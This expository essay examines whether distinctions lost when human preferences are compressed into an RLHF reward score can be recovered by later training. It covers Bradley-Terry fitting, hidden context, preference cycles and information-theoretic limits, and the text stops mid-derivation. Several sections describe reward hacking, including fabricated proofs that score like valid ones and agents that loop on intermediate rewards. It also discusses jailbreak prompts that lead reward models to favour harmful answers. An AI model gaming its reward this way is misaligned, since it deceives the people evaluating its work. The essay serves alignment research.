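# Whether distinctions lost from a reward model can be detected and recovered after the policy has been trained

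## How human judgements become a score and then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots, using people's judgements of the models' answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as tact, tone and helpfulness.

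A reward model has to represent everything people care about in an answer with a single number. If two answers differ in a way that matters to people but get the same number, training on that number does nothing to favour the better one. Whether further training can recover the difference depends on how judgements become a score and how the score becomes behaviour.

### From comparisons to a score

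An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these differences mattered.

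More detail disappears when developers prepare the data. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. Anthropic still trained the reward model only on which response won. The winning response was judged better than the alternative, but both may have been wrong.

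The reward model is the model that learns from these comparisons to give each response a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

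When two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring response is picked about 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to this average, while one it ranks wrongly by a wide margin adds a lot.

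The formula uses only the differences between scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. In particular, it is not the probability that the answer is correct, a point *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also makes. The guide says the Bradley–Terry formulation still dominates current practice, although *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating grading criteria automatically, describes a shift towards reward models that write a critique or work through a rubric before grading.

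The reward model is usually a language model too, but engineers replace its final output layer with a small one that produces a single number, the score. The model represents the prompt and response as an embedding, a long list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

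### From a score to a policy

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. The obvious plan would be to push it towards the highest scores available. This tends to go wrong, because the reward model learned from a limited sample of text and its scores become unreliable on text unlike that sample. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started:

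$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before reward training, which has normally already been trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. The second term is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler). It averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the current policy's responses, so it is zero when the two policies match and grows as the current policy produces more responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the average score must rise to offset a given increase in this average. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then searches for a good policy by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and slightly adjusting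 the model's parameters.

Apart from the choice of prompts, the score and the reference policy are the only parts of this objective that carry information about what people want.

Other methods change one part of this process. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses from it and returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. This works because the best policy under the objective above is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score over $\beta$. AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a language model. Checkable rewards, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, replace the learned score with the result of an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly, which is often 0 or 1.

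These methods can lose different distinctions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data. When the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences, DPO still reaches the best policy but RLHF may not. When the policy is too limited instead, RLHF has the advantage. Some losses therefore happen in the reward model rather than in the comparisons, and a method without a separate reward model can avoid them.

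Developers now combine the methods. The introduction to the RLHF Book describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on written examples and on checkable rewards. It also says that reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of the computing budget. According to Lambert, there is no public information on how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

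### Value compression

Value compression means reducing many human concerns to a reward score that keeps only some of the differences between them. For example, a maths teacher who is short of time might mark only the final line of each proof. A student who proved the theorem and a student who copied the conclusion and invented the steps leading to it would then both get full marks.

In this example, the validity of the proof is a missing distinction, meaning one that matters to people but does not change the score. A misweighted distinction changes the score by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. Length is a familiar example of misweighting, since annotators tend to favour longer answers and reward models learn to give them higher scores, even where a short answer would have been better. All responses to a prompt that receive the same score form an equal-reward class, so the two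 proofs belong to the same class.

A pass-or-fail test sorts every possible response to a prompt into two equal-reward classes. Learned reward models produce decimals, and two long texts almost never tie exactly, so for these models the equal-reward class is an idealisation. A difference between the two proofs' scores matters here only if the score is responding to validity rather than to something unrelated. The score may fail to respond to validity because the embedding is too coarse and puts both proofs at the same point. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) measures this loss separately from a reward model's other errors.

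The true reward is an idealised score that reflects everything the people concerned care about. The proxy reward is the score that training uses instead. Nobody can observe the true reward, so researchers who want to compare the two must use an imperfect substitute for it, such as expert review or independent tests.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, turn this picture into a general explanation of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. They call it the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let $z$ stand for the many features that people care about in a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The true reward depends on all of them, $r^{\star}(x,y) = f(z;x,y)$. The evaluator computes something poorer,

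$$e(x,y) = C(z;x,y),$$

where $C$ is a compression operator. It loses information because the reward model has limited capacity, because a test may check only the outcome, or because the evaluator can take in only so much text at once. As a result $C$ gives the same score to different behaviours. Wang and colleagues speak of equivalence classes, which are the equal-reward classes defined above, and their example is also a valid proof beside a fabricated argument.

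On this account three forces produce hacking together:

- Objective compression creates blind spots, where the true reward drops and the proxy reward stays high.
- Optimisation amplification pushes the policy into the blind spots, because a high score is often cheaper to reach there. It takes less work to invent a plausible step in a proof than to find a correct one.
- Co-adaptation sets in when developers revise the evaluator in response to the policy and then train the policy again. The two can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

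Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits that survive the compression intact, such as length and deferential formatting. These traits are easy to represent in a single score and easy to produce, so far too much of the optimisation goes into them.

The hypothesis applies to every source of reward. Human feedback reduces values that vary with context to one number. With AI feedback, the target is a compressed version of another model's representation of human values. A checker of final answers does not evaluate the reasoning. This breadth helps classify known failures, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, and the hypothesis gives no rule for when a particular loss of information will do harm. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", but "inevitable" is too strong.

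*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that compression alone does not prove that hacking will follow, because a single number can carry the whole ordering that a task needs. For example, if a proxy reward equals the true reward plus a constant, every value is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all responses exactly as the true reward does. Picking the top scorer from an ever larger pool therefore cannot systematically make things worse. Wang and colleagues likewise define a reward as misspecified only if the proxy fails to preserve the ordering of the true reward, so a score can discard nearly everything about a response and still not be misspecified.

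The harm from a proxy reward's errors depends on which responses it misjudges. Wahi gives a toy example with five possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 0.9, in which the reference policy earns 0.31 on average. One proxy gives its top score to a bad response, worth 0.1, that the reference policy produces only once in 200 tries. Under best-of-n selection, the average true reward first climbs to about 0.68, because the proxy is right about most of the common responses. It then sinks towards 0.1 as n becomes large enough that the sampled responses nearly always include the overrated one. A second proxy overrates a worthless response that makes up half of the reference policy's output, and the true reward falls from the start. The true reward in this example is a single number, so none of the harm comes from using one number in place of several.

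*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, states that for any scalar reward "there will always be quality dimensions it structurally cannot express". This is compatible with Wahi's point. For example, an exam total can put candidates in the right order without showing which questions each one got right.

Wahi's point depends on there being a right order. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that human values in general have none. If liberty and equality share no common measure, a score that ranks every case has settled some conflicts arbitrarily. This objection has force against a reward meant to cover everything people value, but much less against one that judges whether a proof is valid. Wahi's claim concerns only the ordering needed for a particular task.

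### The claim in a strong and a weak form

Suppose a reward model gives valid and fabricated proofs the same score. The claim that later optimisation cannot restore the missing distinction comes in two forms.

The strong form of the claim is that later training can never restore a distinction the reward model has lost. If the reward model no longer distinguishes the two kinds of proof, no further training would teach the policy to prefer the valid kind, whatever data or feedback it used.

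In the weak form, later optimisation cannot restore the distinction if the reward is its only source of information about which proofs people want, even with a better algorithm or a longer run. The distinction might still be recoverable from another source, such as the reference policy, fresh comparisons or a repair of the reward.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) makes an argument similar to the weak form about the human side of the pipeline. It treats feedback as a channel of limited capacity and derives a minimum error that more judgements through the same channel cannot reduce. Spizzirri's argument also depends on whether new information can still enter. Spizzirri holds that the trouble begins at "closure", when a specification stops updating from the process it governs, and does not direct the argument at specifications that keep changing.

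A single policy that regained a missing distinction using new comparisons would refute the strong form but not the weak form. Refuting the weak form would require a policy that regained the distinction guided only by the defective score.

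## The ways a distinction goes missing from a reward model

Whether later training could recover the difference between a valid proof and a fabricated one depends partly on where that difference disappeared. There are four places to look:

- The evaluator could not see the difference, or nobody asked about it.
- Evaluators saw it but judged it differently from one another, or under different circumstances, and the fit averaged their judgements.
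- The embedding puts both responses at the same point, so the final layer has to give them the same score.
- The pooled preferences run in a cycle, which no single score can express.

A reward model can also misweight a distinction, for example by preferring long answers too strongly. A developer could measure and correct that effect in the scores, but a missing distinction has no effect to correct. The same mechanism can produce either fault, depending on the numbers involved.

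### Differences that evaluators miss

In an early experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to separate what an AI system did from what the evaluator believes it did. In their model a piece of behaviour has features $\omega$, such as "the hand holds the ball". Each feature is present to a true extent $\lambda_\omega$, the evaluator believes it is present to an extent $\varepsilon_\omega$, and the evaluator values it by an amount $R_\omega$. The true worth of the behaviour and the evaluator's judgement of it are then

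$$G_{\text{true}} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{judged}} = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega R_\omega.$$

Two pieces of behaviour that differ in $\lambda$ get the same judgement if they leave the evaluator with the same $\varepsilon$. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who lacks the competence to check an attempted proof. The evaluator's labels carry no information about whether the proof is correct, even if the evaluator cares a great deal about correctness. Labels from more evaluators with the same blind spot would not add that information.

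Future consequences are also hard for people to judge. *RLHS* (2025) describes how RLHF can encourage deceptive or inaccurate answers, because people give feedback based on their immediate impression of an answer and have to guess its consequences. The paper proposes simulating the outcome before collecting feedback. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better.

Sometimes evaluators could easily have seen the difference but were told to judge something else. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters labelled half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on each half. On helpfulness comparisons, the model trained only on harmlessness agreed with the human raters 49.5% of the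 time, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness. A reward model that missed the distinction would agree about 50% of the time, but so could one that favoured helpfulness on some prompts and penalised it on others.

The helpfulness model had the opposite weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model. This looks more like misweighting, since complying is usually more "helpful" than refusing.

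### Judgements averaged over hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. This can include the annotator's identity, the question the annotator was answering, a circumstance such as the date, or random error in the annotator's judgement.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. The company that runs it asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most do not, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. High-income students gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

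Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income students, the rest are low-income students, and everyone prefers the answer that suits their own situation. If there are only two answers, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, the Bradley–Terry fit scores the one without the grant $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points higher. This lead would be the same whether the grant was worth a little or a lot to the low-income students. If mentioning it makes the answer one unit less useful to a high-income student and ten units more useful to a low-income student, the average student is 1.2 units better off with the mention. The score therefore favours the wrong answer, and the distinction is misweighted. If the two groups were the same size, the lead would be zero and the distinction would be missing. In both cases, the score fails to capture that the better answer depends on who is asking.

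With more than two responses, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response drawn at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They assume unlimited comparisons and let every response have its own freely adjustable score. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and draw $z$ from the responses that developers use for comparison. The training loss reaches its minimum where its slope with respect to each score is zero, and this condition works out as

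$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]}_{\text{Borda count of } y} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$. Training therefore moves each score until the predicted win rate matches the real one. Since the predicted win rate always rises with $r(y)$, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Two responses are in the same equal-reward class exactly when their average win rates are equal, regardless of who preferred them or which responses they beat.

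Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. A response that nobody much objects to can beat one that some people love and others dislike, and the standard complaint is that this rewards blandness. The result also depends on which responses are in the comparison set. A language model often produces many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding more of them can change the scores of other answers even when nobody's preferences have changed.

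Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which discards even more information because a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split become the same label. The fitted reward model then ranks responses by a different rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many of these head-to-head votes each response wins.

There is a case for the averaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the fitted scores rank responses by their average utility, as one would want. The two rankings can differ because the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses. Even if the grant answer is worth ten times as much to a low-income student as any other, it counts only as that student's top choice. This hurts the student, but it also limits the weight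 of extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it receives.

HH-RLHF shows the effect on real data. When the team trained one reward model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves, the question each rater had answered became hidden context. The combined model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts, a rate between those of the models trained on each half alone.

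### What the averaging costs users

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion. It is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could give users, divided by the average utility of the policy that the training method produces, in the worst case over possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing was lost. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number $s$ (β in their notation) sets how consistently users choose the response they value more. With $s = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99.3% of the time.

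Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $s = 5$ and one special response is worth 1 to about 2.5% of users and nothing to everyone else. Every other response is worth 0.01 to the majority and nothing to the minority. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of responses, so all the fitted scores are equal, even though the special response is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other to the average user. The minority almost always choose it, but they would choose it nearly as often if they cared half as much, so their choices understate how much they care. If each user supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below roughly $s/2$.

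How close RLHF comes to this limit depends on the KL penalty. Without one, Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion is at least about $s$ for large $s$ and grows no faster than $s^2$. A limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy makes things much worse, and the distortion can then grow exponentially in $s$. Their example has three responses:

- Response $c$ is worth 1 to nearly everyone. It appears in almost every comparison, but the reference policy almost never produces it.
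- Response $a$ is worth $1/s$ to nearly everyone.
- Response $b$ is worth 1 to a tiny minority and nothing to the rest.

Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$. But the minority reliably votes for $b$, so $b$ loses slightly less often and gets a higher score than $a$. The policy is not allowed to move far enough to produce $c$ with any frequency, so it moves to $b$. With $s = 10$, a minority of one user in 5,000 is enough to cause this, and the trained policy is then about 500 times less useful on average than one that gives $a$.

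Gölz and colleagues recommend an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in pairwise comparisons, without fitting any scores. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level of about $s/2$.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compared and the responses that the reference policy gives. They show that distortion grows roughly in proportion to $s \times B$ for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, in a representative range of KL strengths, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions of responses. When the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.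 According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had pointed out that their example relied on a large mismatch, and they left the matching case open. Together the papers give a good reason to collect comparisons on the reference policy's own responses, and a weaker reason to abandon RLHF. Neither paper removes the floor of about $s/2$. Oko and colleagues call RLHF a decent aligner relative to the best that any method could do, and even the best method cannot find the special response in the 50–50 example.

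### Responses that share an embedding

A reward model can be unable to use a distinction that the labels show clearly. If the embedding represents a valid proof and a fabricated one identically, they get the same score even if every annotator preferred the valid one. Two long proofs that differ only in one minus sign might have nearly identical embeddings.

A difference between two responses can also survive in the embedding and disappear in the final layer, if it leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The responses then get identical scores, just as they would if the embedding had merged them. This loss is less serious than a merged embedding, which a new final layer could not fix, because the difference is still there for a new final layer to use.

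### Preferences that run in a cycle

Suppose that annotators compare a short answer A, a detailed answer B and a heavily hedged answer C. From best to worst, a third of the annotators rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

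*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that what the reward model learns in this situation depends on which pairs developers happened to collect. If all three pairs are equally common, each answer wins half of its comparisons on average, and all three get the same score. The distinctions are then missing, even though every pair had a two-to-one majority. If the dataset contains only A against B and B against C, the model scores A $\log 2$ above B and B $\log 2$ above C, which puts A $2\log 2$ above C. It therefore predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do, so the distinction between A and C is misweighted and in the wrong direction.

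*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that multi-dimensional reward models still decide using a single score or a linear combination of scores, so they cannot represent cyclic preferences. Models that take two responses at once and predict the winner can. The early ones took a lot of computation to run, because ranking $K$ responses required a number of comparisons proportional to $K^2$.

Cycles occur in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating a large preference dataset, reports that they typically appear as clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses. The pipeline checks these labels against a trusted reward model, corrects or down-weights those that contradict it, and then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This is sensible if the cycle comes from careless labelling, but if it comes from groups of people who want different things, the cleaning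 removes the evidence of their disagreement.

### Dividing the error between the embedding and the cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* brings the last two causes into a single equation. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference for a pair of responses, meaning the probability, averaged over annotators, of preferring the first to the second. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. The excess loss is the amount by which a reward model's training loss exceeds $\mathcal{L}^*$, the loss of a predictor that knew every pooled preference exactly. It splits into two parts:

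$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. The embedding loss is the information lost when the embedding merges responses. The agreement cost is the error that remains because a single score cannot match even the averaged preferences. The split is exact because the score can vary only where the embedding does.

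The paper's example has three responses, each described by two yes-or-no features: $y_1 = (1,0)$, $y_2 = (0,1)$ and $y_3 = (1,1)$. Two-thirds of the pooled preferences favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, two-thirds $y_2$ over $y_3$, and two-thirds $y_3$ over $y_1$, the same proportions as in the example of the three answers.

An embedding that keeps only the first feature puts $y_1$ and $y_3$ at the same point. The reward model must then give them equal scores, so it predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ half the time, when the true figure is one-third.

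A finer embedding that keeps both features separates all three responses. To match a two-thirds preference, the favoured response needs a lead of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Going round the loop, the preferences therefore call for leads that add up to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. But the leads of any real score add up to zero, because the sum adds each response's score once and subtracts it once:

$$\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) + \big(r(y_2)-r(y_3)\big) + \big(r(y_3)-r(y_1)\big) = 0.$$

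In this example, the finer embedding does not reduce the excess loss. With the coarse embedding, the averaged preferences are all one-half, and the excess loss is entirely embedding loss, about 0.057 for each pair of different responses. The finer embedding reduces the embedding loss to zero, but the best available score gives all three responses the same value, so the loss of about 0.057 per pair moves to the agreement term.

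The general result is a lower bound on the excess loss, for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the averaged preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* \;\geq\; 2e_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^{\,\delta}.$$

The term $e_d$ is the average squared gap between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$ for an embedding of dimension $d$. $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one-half by at least $\delta$, and $\ell_\delta$ is the score lead that such a majority requires. As the embedding becomes finer, $e_d$ never increases. The paper also proves that a lower bound on the cycle term never decreases, because an embedding that separates more responses exposes more cycles.

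The experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). The researchers represented each item with a pretrained sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into an embedding, and varied the number of dimensions. On all the datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Of the real datasets, only MT-Bench involves a language model's responses, and none of the experiments used the embedding of a full-sized reward model.

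If a finer embedding keeps everything a coarser one had, any score computed from the coarse embedding can also be computed from the fine one. With an unrestricted final layer and a perfect fit, extra detail therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. If the total loss reaches a minimum at an intermediate level of detail and then rises, the cause must be a restriction on the scores, an imperfect fit, or embeddings that do not nest in this way. It is safer to conclude that richer embeddings bring diminishing returns. They recover distinctions that the old embedding merged, but they cannot make a single score represent a cycle, and some of the added detail may only reveal cycles.

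Repeating joint training has no built-in tendency to restore a distinction that the embedding has merged. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies a procedure in which each round fits the embedding and the score together, then shifts the distribution of responses towards those with high scores. The embedding error grows whenever the shift favours responses that the embedding already represents badly, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. In a ten-round test on synthetic data, the total excess loss and the embedding error both increased, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension. The paper also proves that the process can settle only when every response still in use has the same score. That proof assumes the distribution shifts further every round, whereas ordinary RLHF has a KL penalty and can settle while the scores still differ.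 The result about embedding error is therefore more relevant to practice.

### Means mistaken for ends

Comparisons can also hide the difference between what people want for its own sake and what they choose as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and be thinking of her health. In the first case a good assistant would cook more vegetables, and in the second it would look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so the distinction is missing from the data. This leads to misweighting in the reward, because vegetables get credit that belongs to health.

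A small amount of misplaced credit can do great harm. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. To reach the goal, which has a large reward, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. After reaching the goal it returns to the common state, which it has only a small chance of leaving at each step. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the chance of leaving is 0.01. An agent that always heads for the goal then averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5, a twentieth of the goal's value, because people approve of getting there. Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state forever yields 5 per step, while repeatedly returning to the goal yields about 1. Under the true reward, staying in the intermediate state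 yields −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons produces this error by itself. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they consider both where each clip is heading and what happens in it, but the standard fit assumes they consider only the latter. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the expected future value of each state, up to a constant, so a state can get a high reward for what is likely to follow it even if nothing good has happened yet.

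Something similar happened when researchers trained an agent on a learned reward to play Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learned from transcripts of professional sessions. It might keep persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never build up to the longer periods that a cure requires, because a cured patient would stop coming. The harm in all these cases comes from collecting the same intermediate reward repeatedly. A chatbot that receives one score for one answer has less opportunity to do this than an agent working on a long task.

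## The argument that further optimisation cannot restore what is missing

The weak form of the claim rests on a short argument:

1. Training learns what people value only through the reward.
2. Processing a signal adds no information about the signal's source.
3. So the policy cannot come to track a missing distinction as something people value.

A capable model may be able to identify valid proofs by checking their steps and still have no evidence that people want them. We can separate these two kinds of information by imagining one world in which people want valid proofs and another in which they only want proofs that read well. If training would produce the same policy in both worlds, the policy does not track validity as something people value, however many valid proofs it writes.

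### Processing a signal adds nothing about its source

The second premise is a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let $V$ stand for what people value, $r$ for the reward model and $\pi$ for the trained policy. The mutual information $I(V;r)$ measures how much knowing $r$ reduces uncertainty about $V$, and it is zero when $r$ is no help at all. If training computes $\pi$ from $r$ alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with $V$, then

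$$I(V;\pi) \leq I(V;r).$$

If a maths teacher marks only the final line of each proof, a parent cannot tell from the mark whether the student made up the steps, however long they study it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the inequality to language models. Going from human comparisons to a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy creates none. The policy writes many new responses during training, but the reward model scores them, and its scores contain only what it learned from the original comparisons.

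Training a policy through a reward model usually gives better results than fitting it directly to the comparisons, even though the reward model can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model and policy that can express the same set of preferences. They then use summarisation experiments to test why the results differ in practice. The best-supported explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple checker is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple checker.

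The inequality limits what a policy can learn about people's values, but not how skilfully the policy uses the information it has. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing proofs that score highly, but this improvement is not evidence against the second premise.

### Ambiguity passes to everything computed from the reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the same idea without probabilities. Let $f$ be the function that takes a true reward and returns the data that people with that reward would supply, such as their comparisons. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of such data can be used to tell whether people hold $R_1$ or $R_2$. Grouping all possible rewards by the data they produce gives what Skalse and colleagues call the invariance partition of $f$.

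Now suppose that a later step $h$ uses only this data, so that the final result is $g(R) = h(f(R))$. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$,

$$g(R_1) = h(f(R_1)) = h(f(R_2)) = g(R_2).$$

Anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If evaluators cannot check proofs, they make the same comparisons whether the goal is valid proofs or readable ones. Both cases therefore yield identical reward models, and identical policies if training uses only the reward model. Replacing the training algorithm $h$ with a better one changes the policy in the same way in both cases.

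Some ambiguity is harmless, and Skalse and colleagues also state precisely when. An application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in that application. For example, comparisons cannot determine whether every score should be five points higher, but that shift would not change any policy. Tolerance varies with the application. Picking the single highest-scoring response requires only the order of the scores, so doubling them all makes no difference. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which changes the policy.

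Comparisons from people who make Bradley–Terry errors leave less ambiguity about the reward than comparisons from people who never make mistakes, because the error rate shows how large the gap between two responses is, whereas infallible annotators would reveal only which response is better. This result assumes unlimited data and errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which real annotators' errors will not.

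Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also become harmful in another. Suppose half the emails an agent sends arrive and half bounce. One reward function gives 1 point for every email sent, and another gives 2 points for each email that arrives and none for a bounce. Both average 1 point per email, so an expert maximising average reward would behave the same under either. If someone then repairs the mail server so that every email arrives, sending one is worth 1 point under the first function and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data determine only averages like these, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

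### Equal scores keep the reference policy's odds

For the KL-penalised objective, there is an exact account of what happens to responses with equal scores. Take a single prompt. If we add a little probability to response $y$, the objective changes at the rate

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right).$$

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise we could improve the policy by moving probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rates equal and rearranging gives

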